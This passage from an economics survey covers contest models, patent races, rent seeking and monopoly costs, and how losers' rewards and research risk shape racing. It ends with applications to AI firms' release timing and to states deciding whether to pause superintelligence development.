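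Adding challengers does not necessarily put more pressure on the leader. If one strong rival faces several equal but weaker ones in an all-pay auction, there are many equilibria, and average total spending differs between them. The 1996 paper shows that spending is highest when only one challenger takes part. If the prize is worth 100 to the leader and 50 to each challenger, average total spending is 37.5 with one challenger and about 36 with two who take part on equal terms.

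All these results assume that each rival knows exactly how much the other values winning. Kirkegaard shows that this assumption matters a great deal in an all-pay auction. If rivals know only how likely each of the other's possible valuations is, giving one of two equal rivals a slight advantage makes both spend more on average. The rival whose valuation is lower on average may still have the higher one in a given contest. A very large advantage still drives the weaker rival's spending towards zero. A clear and well-known lead is therefore likely to reduce spending in such a contest, but a small or uncertain one may increase it.

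### From contests back to patent races

Loury's patent race is closely related to a Tullock contest. In the earlier example, with interest at 5 percent, a firm that spends x when all the firms together spend X expects

prize × x / (X + 5) − x

The 5 is the interest rate divided by the 0.01 a year that each unit of spending adds to the discovery rate. As the interest rate falls towards zero, this term disappears, and what remains is the payoff in a Tullock contest with R = 1. Total spending for a prize of 100 converges as well:

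| Rivals | Patent race, 5% interest | Patent race, 1% interest | Tullock contest, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| 10 | 86 | 89 | 90 |

The joint optimum changes much more. Together, the firms would do best to spend 17 at 5 percent interest but only 9 at 1 percent, because an earlier discovery is worth more to them when interest is higher. In the Tullock contest, the date has no value, so the rivals would jointly do best to spend next to nothing and leave the winner to chance. In a contest model with a fixed prize, rivals therefore always spend too much from their joint point of view. This result comes from leaving out the date, so it is not evidence that a real race is too fast.

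Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, proved a more general equivalence. Jia and colleagues list its conditions for patent races:

- The interest rate approaches zero.
- A firm's discovery rate equals its spending raised to the power R, with R no greater than 1.
- The prize is at most n²/(n − 1).

The prize is limited because, in the model's units, the discovery rate cannot exceed 1. With two rivals, the largest allowed prize is 4, and each rival then spends exactly 1. Because R is also limited, results for the all-pay auction, or for Tullock contests with R of 2 or more, do not carry over to a patent race through this equivalence.

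Baye and Hoppe also cover innovation tournaments, where the best idea wins rather than the first. Each firm pays for a whole number of trials, each trial produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the most valuable idea gets the patent. A firm that runs three of the four trials has a 75 percent chance of winning, as in a raffle. In the basic version, the prize grows with the total number of trials because the best idea improves with more trials, though each additional trial adds less. A tournament can also match a contest with a fixed prize if the modeller adjusts the distribution of the ideas' values.

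Lee and Wilde's race, where firms pay every year until one succeeds, does not reduce to a Tullock contest, because a firm's total spending depends on how soon a rival finishes, even when the interest rate is zero. The Tullock result that each contestant spends less as the number of contestants grows beyond two does not carry over to yearly spending in that race.

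## Deciding how much of the spending is waste: the social cost of monopoly

Contest models show what share of the prize rivals spend, but that spending is waste only to the extent that it uses up something of value and leaves nothing useful behind. Economists worked out this distinction in a long argument about monopoly. Their estimates of its cost ranged from almost nothing to a sizeable part of a country's income, depending on how they treated the spending.

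### The triangle and the rectangle

Suppose a product costs 10 a unit to make, and customers buy one fewer unit each time the price rises by 1. If competing firms sell it at cost, customers buy 20 units. A monopolist makes the most profit, 100, by charging 20 and selling 10 units.

Customers lose 150 from the change. They pay 100 more for the ten units they still buy, and the monopolist receives that 100. The other 50, which nobody receives, is what customers used to gain from the ten units they no longer buy. Each of those units was worth between 10 and 20 to somebody and cost 10 to make, so buyers gained an average of 5 on each.

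In the standard diagram of price against quantity, the profit is a rectangle and the lost 50 is a triangle. Economists long counted only the triangle, called the *deadweight loss*, as a cost to society.

Harberger's *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (1954, reprinted in 2009) contained the first estimate of the triangles for a whole economy. Wellford's *Introduction to Harberger's Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (2009) describes the method. Harberger averaged the profit rates of 73 American manufacturing industries over five years in the late 1920s, took the overall average as the competitive rate, and used each industry's deviation from it to estimate how far its prices were from competitive levels. He estimated the total loss at less than a tenth of one percent of national income. Many economists at the time thought that monopolies controlled 20 to 40 percent of the American economy,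 and Harberger's small estimate helped make antitrust policy more cautious.

As the price increase gets smaller, the triangle shrinks much faster than the rectangle. If the price in the example rises only from 10 to 11, customers buy 19 units, the rectangle is 19 and the triangle is 0.5. Anyone who observes small price increases therefore finds tiny triangles, and the social cost depends almost entirely on what happens to the rectangle.

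### How rivals use up the rectangle

In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) illustrates the argument of his 1967 paper with a firm that spends $99 to drive out its competitors and then earns a monopoly profit of $100. Properly kept accounts will show a profit of only $1. An economist who looks for monopoly in recorded profits, as Harberger did, will find almost none, even though the firm used up $99 to get its monopoly.

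Tullock compared this to theft. Stealing a radio only transfers it, but thieves use up time and tools, and owners buy locks. Customers may likewise spend money trying to stop a monopoly.

In the example, the social cost is the triangle plus whatever part of the profit the rivals use up:

| Share of the profit spent | Triangle | Resources used up | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
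| Half | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All | 50 | 100 | 150 |

In the lottery form of the contest, two equal rivals together spend half the prize and ten together spend 90 percent of it, so the social cost would be 100 with two rivals and 140 with ten.

Krueger named this kind of spending *rent seeking* in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studied countries that limit imports by licence. A licence holder can buy cheaply abroad and sell at a high price at home, so people compete for licences in ways that depend on how officials allocate them. If officials allocate licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms build factories they don't need. If officials allocate them in proportion to applications, too many small wholesalers enter the trade. If officials decide case by case, businesses pay for trips to the capital and for bribes. Krueger argued that bribery wastes resources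 as well as transferring money, because the prospect of bribes leads people to spend years qualifying for government jobs.

Krueger valued the rents in India in 1964 at 7.3 percent of national income, with import licences making up about 70 percent of the total. Krueger based the estimate for Turkey in 1968 on a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of imports. These goods cost importers 1,443 million lira, including duties, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed a 50 percent markup for normal wholesaling costs, which left 1,404 million as the value of the licences. Extended to all imports, this implied rents of about 15 percent of gross national product (GNP).

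These figures measure the value of the prizes, not the spending to win them. In Krueger's model the two are equal, because people leave farming to compete for licences until they earn no more on average than farmers do. In practice, the value of the prizes is better read as an upper limit on the spending. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) corrects articles that cite Krueger's percentage as the amount of rent seeking, although it misattributes India's 7.3 percent to Turkey.

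Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, also counted the full value of the rents as a cost. They included rents from controls on trade, capital, goods and labor, and estimated the cost at 30 to 45 percent of India's GNP for 1980–81. If people spent only half of what the rents were worth on seeking them, the cost would be half as large.

### Posner's model

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, stated the assumptions under which the whole rectangle is a social cost:

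- Becoming a monopolist is itself a competitive activity, so firms spend until the expected profit from trying is zero.
- The resources they use are available at constant cost. If firms hire more lobbyists, for example, lobbyists' pay does not rise.

Suppose ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each will spend $100,000, so together they spend the full million. The winner still comes out $900,000 ahead. Posner suggested that the cost had largely escaped notice because most of it lies in failed lobbying campaigns and other unsuccessful attempts.

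Firms can also use up the profit after they obtain it. When American regulators held air fares above cost, the airlines competed by offering better service until their costs rose to match the fares.

Posner applied the model to Harberger's numbers. Harberger's average price increase of about 6 percent implies a triangle about 3 percent the size of the rectangle. If the triangles are 0.1 percent of GNP, the rectangles are 3.3 percent and the total social cost is 3.4 percent. But Posner did not trust this figure either, because Harberger had inferred the price increases from profit rates, which will look normal if firms spend their monopoly profits on getting the monopoly.

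Posner therefore used studies of prices and estimated the social cost of regulation at 1.7 percent of GNP, compared with 0.6 percent for monopoly in manufacturing and mining. The 1974 working paper appears to understate the cost of regulation. It reports that regulation raised air fares by 66 percent, which makes the rectangle about 40 percent of airline revenue, and that the triangle is half the rectangle. Together they should be about 60 percent of revenue, but the paper gives 20 percent, which is the triangle alone. Correcting this would strengthen Posner's conclusion that regulation costs more than private monopoly. In the version published in 1975, Posner called the estimates highly tentative.

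### Cowling and Mueller's larger estimates

Posner thought private monopoly was a fairly small problem. Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, disagreed, and made four criticisms of Harberger's method:

- Harberger combined small price increases with an assumption that customers respond only weakly to price. A monopolist with such customers would have raised the price further.
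- The average profit rate already contains some monopoly profit, so it is too high to serve as the competitive rate.
- Averages for whole industries let one firm's losses hide another's monopoly profits.
- Harberger left out spending to gain or keep a monopoly.

Cowling and Mueller assumed instead that each firm charges the price that maximizes its profit. The triangle is then half the profit, as in the example. They used data on 734 large American companies and about a hundred British ones, and expressed the cost as a share of gross corporate product, the part of national output that companies produce.

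| Counted as social cost | US, 1963–66 | UK, 1968–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Triangle, with advertising treated as hidden profit | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| The same, plus all advertising | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus after-tax monopoly profits | 13.1% | 7.2% |

They added after-tax profits as a rough estimate of what other firms spend trying to win those profits for themselves.

By the last measure, General Motors alone cost the United States more than a quarter of one percent of GNP, over twice Harberger's figure for the whole economy. The telephone company AT&T came second, with a social cost of about $1 billion a year. AT&T earned less than the competitive return on its capital, so its triangle was zero by the first measure, and the whole $1 billion came from its advertising. Cowling and Mueller acknowledged that treating all advertising as waste was extreme and overstated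 the cost to the extent that advertising informs customers.

The first row is also open to dispute. The economist Dean Worcester had argued that a firm may keep its price below the monopoly level because it fears new competitors, regulators or bad publicity. If the monopolist in the example charges 11, its profit is 19. Cowling and Mueller's rule then puts the triangle at 9.5, when it is actually 0.5. Cowling and Mueller answered that this objection assumes that firms do not use their market power. They also argued that recorded costs include much spending on defending monopolies, so true profit margins are larger than they look.

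That is a fair reason to distrust Harberger's number, but it does not show that their own figures are right. They calculated each firm's loss separately, so, as they pointed out, their totals do not estimate what a country would gain by ending all monopoly at once.

### Is all the profit spent, and is all the spending wasted?

In 1985, Franklin Fisher criticized Posner's analysis, arguing that rivals need not spend the whole profit and that some of what they spend is useful.

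On the first point, Rogerson (1979), in another paper called *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, had already shown how part of the profit can survive competition for a monopoly. If a government periodically reassigns a monopoly franchise, the current holder may have an advantage at the next hearing. Competition then reduces the weakest participant's expected profit to zero, but not the holder's. Unequal rivals in a contest likewise spend less in total than the prize is worth.

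In *Rent Seeking*, Hillman and Long (2017) say that Tullock, Krueger and Posner all assumed full spending in their early work. Economists can rarely check this assumption because they cannot see most of the spending, and successful rent seekers credit their gains to effort and competence. Tullock later doubted it because he saw far less rent seeking than the size of the prizes would suggest. One of his explanations was that many prizes go to whole groups. A tariff, for example, benefits every firm in an industry, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying, so each firm is tempted to let others pay.

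Posner had already conceded part of the second point in his paper. Passengers benefited from the better service on regulated airlines, so not all of the airlines' extra spending was waste. But passengers valued the improvement at less than it cost, since otherwise the airlines would have offered it without the price floor.

Posner also conceded that if the resources used to compete for a monopoly are scarce, some of the spending becomes extra income for whoever supplies them. Suppose two firms bid for the same lobbyist and push the fee from 10 to 40. The additional 30 is a transfer to the lobbyist, but it becomes a social cost later if high fees lead people to give up productive work and become lobbyists.

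Fisher's criticisms do not show that Harberger's tiny estimate was right. They mean that the social cost in the example could be anywhere from 50 to 150, depending on facts about each market that the diagram does not show.

Some waste also arises inside firms. Cowling and Mueller suggested that managers and other groups in a company compete for shares of its monopoly profit, which raises its recorded costs. The Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs* reviews histories of industries that lost their monopolies. Productivity often doubled within a few years, which suggests that the monopolies had been wasting inputs worth as much as 20 to 30 percent of the industry's value added. Such waste would be in addition to anything firms spent to get the monopoly.

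### How the argument entered antitrust

Posner used the rectangle to argue against mergers that reduce competition. Oliver Williamson had shown in 1968 that even a small cost saving can outweigh the triangle. Suppose a merger raises the price in the example from 10 to 11 and lowers the cost of each unit from 10 to 9.5. The triangle is 0.5 and the cost saving on 19 units is 9.5, so the merger looks worthwhile. But the merger also brings a profit of 28.5. If firms spend that much competing for the profit, or getting the merger approved, the merger costs society 29 and saves only 9.5. Posner concluded that courts had some justification for refusing to consider cost savings as a defense. His conclusion depends on firms spending much of the profit. In this example, the merger is still worthwhile if they spend less than about a third of it.

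Cowling and Mueller proposed their list of the costliest firms as a starting point for antitrust enforcement. They wanted enforcers to consider what firms spend to create and protect monopolies, as well as their prices and profits. They also warned that tougher enforcement would lead companies to spend more defending themselves. According to Wellford, defenders of antitrust later cited rent seeking as one reason the law should address more than the deadweight-loss triangle.

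More competition is not always better under this argument. Krueger noted that giving all the import licences to a single firm will generally leave a country with a higher real income than letting many firms compete for them, although the distribution of that income may be worse. Posner preferred to change how rivals pay. Applicants for an American television licence then spent money on hearings to show that they would serve the public interest. In an auction, the winner's money would go to the government instead of being used up on hearings.

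### Waste in a research race

A research race produces something new, so the diagram has a different meaning. Suppose competing firms already sell the product in the example, and rivals use up 100 fighting to monopolize it. Customers gained 200 from the product before the fight and gain 50 afterwards, so society has lost 150. Now suppose nobody has invented the product, and rivals spend 100 racing for the patent. Customers gained nothing before the race and gain 50 afterwards, so society is better off by 50, even though the rivals have used up the entire prize in both cases.

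Posner recognized this exception. When a free market would produce too little of something, the prospect of a monopoly can attract the missing resources. Posner called this the economic justification of the patent system. Patents also save inventors some of the money they would otherwise spend on keeping their work secret.

Even so, rivals in a research race can waste a great deal. In the patent race with a prize of 100 and interest at 5 percent, the firms' joint loss is the difference between what they net when they race and the 60 they could net under a common plan:

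| Rivals | Total spending | Joint loss from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 19 |
| 4 | 72 | 38 |
| 10 | 86 | 51 |
| Unlimited | 95 | 60 |

The loss to society is smaller than the spending because the firms would have spent 17 under the common plan anyway, and because the extra money brings the discovery forward. The loss is larger if rivals repeat each other's experiments and smaller if others can build on the losers' findings. When laboratories bid up the pay of the same few researchers, their spending also rises faster than the amount of research they do.

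Total spending does not capture the precautions that firms skip. In the original two-speed example, going fast cost the firms no money, so rent dissipation was zero. But racing reduced their combined expected payoff from 100 to 60 because it raised the chance of a disaster.

Cutting precaution can make a race look less wasteful. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100, and each plans to spend 25 on research and 10 on safety tests. Their total spending is 70 percent of the prize. If competition leads both to drop the tests, the figure falls to 50 percent while the danger rises. The level of rent dissipation therefore does not show whether a race is safe. Haddock's farmers, for example, used up their entire surplus without endangering anybody.

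Posner's model does bear on how much precaution firms can afford. Posner argued that a company that has already spent its expected profit on winning a monopoly has nothing to spare, even though people often assume that a monopolist can take on extra costs for the public good without risking bankruptcy. The exception is a lucky company. In the ten-firm example, the winner has $900,000 left that it could spend on precaution, but it gets this money only after the race is over.

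## Setting what the losers receive

In most of the races so far, the losers get nothing. Suppose instead that the loser of the two-speed race gets 50, perhaps by copying the winner's product, unless a disaster wipes out the market. Against a careful rival, a firm now averages 72 by going fast and 75 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it averages 45 by going fast and 48 by being careful. Both firms will therefore be careful. Any loser's reward above about 41 has this effect, because a firm gains less by winning and loses more in a disaster.

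In a contest where timing doesn't matter, paying the loser only reduces what the rivals gain by winning. If the winner gets 100 and the loser 40, two rivals in the lottery form spend 30 between them, just as they would for a prize of 60 with nothing for the loser. In a research race, the loser also cares when the discovery is made. A firm that can copy a discovery wants it made soon, but would rather another firm paid for it.

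### When firms go too fast and when they go too slowly

*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) works out how this affects a race between two identical firms. As in Lee and Wilde's version, both firms pay every year until one succeeds. The winner then gets one reward and the loser another, which may be zero.

Let V be the value of still being in the race, meaning what a firm can expect to gain, after its future costs, while nobody has succeeded. If h1 is the firm's own discovery rate and h2 is its rival's, V satisfies

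interest rate × V = h1 × (winner's reward − V) + h2 × (loser's reward − V) − yearly cost

The left side is the yearly return that an asset worth V should earn. The right side contains the chance of winning times the gain from winning, the chance of losing times the change from losing, and the year's spending.

In the middle term, a firm whose rival succeeds gives up its place in the race, worth V, and receives the loser's reward. If the reward is worth less than V, each firm's effort harms the other, and because neither takes that harm into account, both do too much. If the reward is worth more than V, each firm's effort helps the other, and both do too little. Doraszelski proved that comparing the reward with V always correctly identifies whether the firms do too much or too little when only those two firms benefit from the discovery.

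In his numerical examples, effort equals the yearly discovery rate and interest is 5 percent. When the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing, each firm's effort is 0.167, about twice the joint optimum of 0.085. The discovery takes three years on average, compared with almost six at the joint optimum. The winner gains 0.167 over what its place in the race was worth, while the loser loses a place worth 0.064.

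If the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free, both firms get 0.23. Each firm's effort is then 0.073, compared with 0.129 at the joint optimum, so they take almost seven years to succeed instead of about four. Effort is too low because both firms gain 0.073 whichever one succeeds, and each ignores its rival's half of the total gain when deciding how hard to work.

Doraszelski's equations also give the cases in between:

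| Loser's reward as a share of the winner's | Loser's reward | Value of still being in the race | Each firm's effort | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.064 | 0.167 | 0.085 |
| A quarter | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Half | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| Three quarters | 0.173 | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.119 |
| All | 0.231 | 0.158 | 0.073 | 0.129 |

The firms go at the right speed when the loser gets 52 percent of what the winner gets. If the loser gets less than that, they go too fast, so a race can be wasteful even when the loser gets a fairly large share.

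The joint optimum is higher in the lower rows of the table because the total reward is larger, which gives the firms more reason to want the discovery early. If the total stays at 0.23, a smaller payment to the loser is enough to bring effort down to the joint optimum of 0.085. Doraszelski calculates that this takes 0.158 for the winner and 0.073 for the loser. Giving the loser less than a third of the money halves the pace and leaves each firm better off than under winner-take-all. An equal split would cut effort too far, to 0.048.

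Another way to reach 0.085 is to cut the winner's reward to 0.112 and still give the loser nothing. Each firm's place in the race is then worth only 0.027, compared with 0.073 under the split.

Sharing the prize money sometimes makes rivals work harder. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) studies tournaments in which effort and luck together determine the ranking. Giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most total effort when extreme luck is rare, but sharing it produces more when extreme luck is common, as in sales of creative products. Luck then often decides first place, so with three or more contestants, extra effort may improve a contestant's chance of avoiding the bottom places more than their chance of winning.

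### From getting in first to waiting

The comparison between V and the loser's reward also determines how a firm responds when its rival speeds up. If the loser's reward is below V, a faster rival makes the firm's place in the race less valuable. The firm then has less to give up by finishing, so it speeds up too. Economists call this a *preemption game*, in which each side tries to finish first. If the loser's reward is above V, the firm benefits from a faster rival and slows down to leave the work to it, which makes this a *waiting game*. The pairing is older than Doraszelski's paper and appears in the title of Dasgupta (1988), *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*.

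The result is always a preemption game with perfect patents and a waiting game with free, instant copying. Real patents fall in between. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) reports that losers are almost three times as likely to abandon their invention, and that those who continue must find technical ways around the winner's patent. Losing sets them back, but some evidently still expect to earn something.

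Licensing can reward the loser too. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) found that the usual results about research races need not hold when the losing firm can gain from the discovery. In its model, industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

The comparisons above measure the firms' speed against what would be best for the two firms together. The best speed for society is often higher, because customers and other firms usually gain from a discovery too. In Doraszelski's winner-take-all example, the firms are too slow for society if the discovery's total value to society is more than about 3.1 times the winner's reward. When both firms get the full reward, they are too slow unless that value is less than 0.18 times what each firm receives.

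Doraszelski cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the innovating firm. Those rates can't be compared directly with the ratio of 3.1, but they suggest that research is too slow. He also gives a reason for the opposite view. Companies build "fences" of patents around an invention to block substitutes and improvements, which can make a discovery worth less to society than to its owners.

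Some writers on law and economics have proposed letting later inventors share the market if they make the same discovery independently. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, object that such a rule may turn the race into a waiting game and reward duplicate research. They find winner-take-all preferable in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries. Their argument concerns research that society wants sooner, and the delay they object to may be a benefit where speed itself is dangerous.

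### Releasing an AI system early or late

The results of Choi and colleagues' model depend on what a latecomer to the AI market earns. Two firms each have a system that may be unsafe. Each can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for the harm it is liable for. Firms that release at the same time split the market equally, but a firm that enters after a rival's system has proved safe gets less than half.

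Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 100. There is a 55 percent chance that both systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Tests catch every unsafe system. Releasing early then loses 10 on average in the first period and reveals nothing that a test would not, so the firms would jointly do best to wait. If a latecomer gets 20 percent of the market, each firm expects the following:

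| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 22.5 | 9 |
| Firm releases early | 26 | 17.5 |

Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and get 17.5 instead of the 22.5 they would get if both waited. If the latecomer's share is 45 percent, a firm that releases early alone gets only about 15 while its rival gets about 20, so both firms wait. With these numbers, the firms rush if a latecomer would get less than 28 percent of the market and wait if it would get more than 39 percent. Between those shares, either outcome can occur, because two firms that release together share the first-period loss, and each is therefore more willing to rush if it expects the other to.

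Weaker tests can produce the opposite problem. Suppose the chance that both systems are unsafe is 60 percent, tests catch only three quarters of unsafe systems, and a latecomer gets 40 percent of the market. If both firms wait, each expects about 7. If one releases early, the other learns from the result whether its own system is safe. The early firm then expects 4 and its rival 16, for a total of 20. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and together expect about 14 instead of 20. As in Doraszelski's waiting game, a firm does better when its rival moves first than when both wait.

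Choi and colleagues find a similar pattern when the systems' risks are only partly linked. They analyze cases where both periods count equally and liability equals the profit from a safe system. In these cases, if the chance that a system is unsafe is below two thirds, a larger first-mover advantage shifts the market from too little early release towards a rush. Above two thirds, the size of the advantage does not change which of the two problems can arise.

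The firms' delay lowers their joint profit, but it can benefit the public. Choi and colleagues show that if an unsafe system does enough damage to outsiders and the two periods count about equally, society is best served when neither firm releases early. They suggest reducing the first mover's advantage, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download and modify, and say that direct regulation may be needed where that is not enough.

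The waiting result also depends on the model's assumption that an unsafe release by the pioneer leaves the latecomer intact and better informed. If a failure could destroy both firms, waiting would offer much less protection.

### When states choose whether to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies the loser's reward in a model of two states developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost all economically relevant work. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The race is winner-take-all when W = 1, and the loser does as well as the winner when W = 0.

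Each state either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, which costs each state C. For two equally advanced states, racing against one that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when W is the main thing in dispute and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Two conditions follow from the paper's formulas:

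- Neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause if C is at least 2.59 × W − 1.
- A state does better by pausing even against a racing rival if C is at least 9.86 × W − 1.

| Loser's reward | Mutual pause becomes stable | Race stops being stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (W = 1) | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 0.3 (W = 0.7) | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

If the loser receives nothing, a mutual pause can hold only if loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser receives 30 percent of the winner's reward, that threshold falls by half. When the harm from losing control lies between the values in the two columns, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable. Narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards therefore makes a pause possible at a lower level of harm, but does not guarantee one.

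The model understates what states give up by pausing. In it, states that pause still develop superintelligence, and one of them still collects the full reward, without delay or danger. A real moratorium would postpone that reward, perhaps indefinitely. The thresholds are therefore more useful for seeing how W matters than for predicting when states would stop.

### How to spot the assumption

The assumption that losers receive nothing is easy to miss because authors often leave the loser's payoff out of the formula. Loury's formula, for example, has only one reward term, for the winner. A reader can check such a model by adding a reward for the loser, working out the competitors' choices again, and seeing how large that reward must be before the conclusion changes.

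If timing doesn't matter in a contest and no disaster can happen, only the gap between winning and losing affects behavior, so a model can set the loser's payoff to zero without changing the results, provided it keeps that gap the same. The choice does matter if the loser's reward arrives with the discovery, as in Doraszelski's race, or if a disaster would destroy that reward, as in the two-speed example. Some losers also end up worse off than they were before the race, which a later section discusses.

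Papers on AI often express the assumption as a claim about power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the second mover has no chance of controlling the technology and faces the same risk of total loss whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win, as in Dziuda's argument. The paper also finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first, so its case for racing depends heavily on how little the second mover gets.

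*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states its premise more openly. It describes its race to the bottom on safety as a pessimistic scenario that requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and it acknowledges that AI may not offer one. A later section covers how much followers in AI actually earn.

A conclusion can also survive a generous payment to losers. In Gan's model, every lab keeps a stake in the industry if no catastrophe happens, and the winner gets an additional prize:

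| Loser's reward as a share of the winner's | Computing power used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 95% | 81% |
| A quarter (baseline) | 50% | 75% |
| Half | 8% | 49% |

Giving losers more slows the labs a great deal, but even in the last row the danger is far above the 6 percent that Gan calculates for a common rule. A losing lab receives its stake only when it finishes its own research, so a rival's early success doesn't bring the stake any sooner. The labs therefore have no reason to let another lab finish first, and each still ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others.

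## Asking whether racing firms choose riskier research

A firm in a race chooses what kind of research to do as well as how much. It can use a familiar method that will take about five years, or try an unproven one that might take three years or seven. Economists who study research usually call the unproven method risky because its result is uncertain. In debates about AI, "risky" more often means that a project may harm others, as with the disaster that threatens every firm in the models of Fudenberg and Koh.

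A project can be risky because its results are uncertain or because it could cause harm, and one risk can be present without the other. An unproven battery design may fail without hurting anybody, while a chemical plant built to a standard design can open on schedule and poison a river. The 1980s papers on research risk are about uncertainty rather than harm, specifically *spread*, meaning how far apart the possible results lie.

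### Why a prize for being first rewards spread

Suppose two firms race for a prize worth 100 on the day of discovery. The loser gets nothing, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A steady project takes exactly five years. A gamble costs the same but is equally likely to take three years or seven, so it also takes five years on average.

If both firms choose the steady project, they tie, and each expects half the prize, worth 39.2 today. If firm A gambles instead, it still wins half the time, but its wins come earlier, in year 3, so its expected prize is worth 43.2 today. When the gamble goes badly, A finishes two years late, but it loses no more than it would by finishing a close second, because second place pays nothing.

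More rivals make a wider spread of outcomes more attractive. Against nine steady firms, another steady firm wins one time in ten and has an expected payoff of about 8, while a gambler still wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 43.

Preferring a wider spread of finish dates is not in itself a distortion. Even a lone firm slightly prefers the gamble here, because discounting makes two years gained worth more than two years lost. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, likewise found that a single research program does better with a riskier project than with a safe one of the same expected difficulty. A's gamble also brings the discovery forward on average, since B will finish in year 5 if A is late. It is harder to tell whether competing firms take more or less of this risk than would be best for them jointly. If the prize equals the discovery's full value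 to society, what is best for the firms jointly is also best for society.

### Too little risk or too much

Dasgupta and Stiglitz, who found that research can be too fast, also found that it may involve too little risk-taking. Whether that happens depends heavily on the shape of the gamble. Each project in this table takes five years on average, and the rival always chooses the steady one:

| Firm A's project | Possible dates | A expects | Rival expects | Total |
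|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Year 5 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 78.4 |
| Even gamble | Year 3 or 7, equally likely | 43.2 | 39.2 | 82.4 |
| Long shot | Year 1 (20%) or 6 (80%) | 19.0 | 62.7 | 81.7 |
| Likely lead | Year 4 (80%) or 9 (20%) | 65.8 | 15.7 | 81.5 |

All three gambles raise the total by 3 or 4. But A would refuse the long shot, because the rival would then usually win the prize. A would take the likely lead even if it cost 20 more than the steady project, far more than the pair gains from it. Firms therefore take too little risk when the gamble is a long shot and may take too much when it offers a likely lead.

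de Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, challenged Dasgupta and Stiglitz on this point. They showed that if the distribution of invention dates is symmetric, as in the even gamble, a winner-take-all race cannot be safer than the social optimum and may be riskier. The even gamble shows how. Suppose it costs 1 more than the steady project and A has already taken it. If B gambles too, B's expected winnings rise by 2.1, but A's fall by 1.9. B will pay the extra 1 for a joint gain of only 0.2.

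Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, also traced the gap between the risks firms choose and the risks that would be best for society to skewness, or how lopsided the possible results are. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's result can therefore hold, but only if the projects are lopsided. Applying it to a real industry requires knowing whether the risky projects there are mostly long shots.

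Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, reached the opposite conclusion for a large class of projects. In their model two firms do research, society uses only the better result, and the winner receives that result's full value. In one example, each firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and each firm's expected payoff is 2.33. If one firm switches to a project with results anywhere between 3 and 6, its expected payoff rises to 2.61 and its rival's falls to 2.28.

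When one firm switches to riskier research, its rival still wins half the time. But the rival now loses some contests in which its own result is good and wins some in which its result is poor, so its average win is worth less. The firm that switched ignores this loss, so firms take too much risk. Dasgupta and Maskin's proof assumes that very good results are not too rare compared with moderately good ones, so it doesn't cover many long shots.

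The rules for winning can also encourage or discourage riskier research. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) describes a model by Chen, Pan and Zhang in which challengers divide their effort between research with known returns and research with uncertain returns. The challengers put too much effort into the uncertain kind when the standard for getting a patent is low, and too little when the standard is high.

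In most of these models, firms choose from a limited menu of projects. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer 2026) instead lets each firm choose any distribution of discovery dates, at a cost. In a winner-take-all race, the chance that a firm has succeeded by any given date is at least as high as it would be at the joint optimum. That supports the older finding that racing firms go too fast, but it does not show that their discovery dates are more spread out. Whitmeyer does find more spread in contests where performance determines rank. For a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes raise average performance and also make performance riskier.

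### Projects that are too similar

Rivals also choose how closely to follow each other's methods. Suppose a familiar method works half the time, and a firm that succeeds alone wins a prize of 100, while two that succeed split it equally. If both firms use the familiar method, they succeed or fail together, and each wins 25 on average. If one switches to an unusual method that also works half the time, independently of the first, each wins 37.5 on average. The chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 50 to 75 percent.

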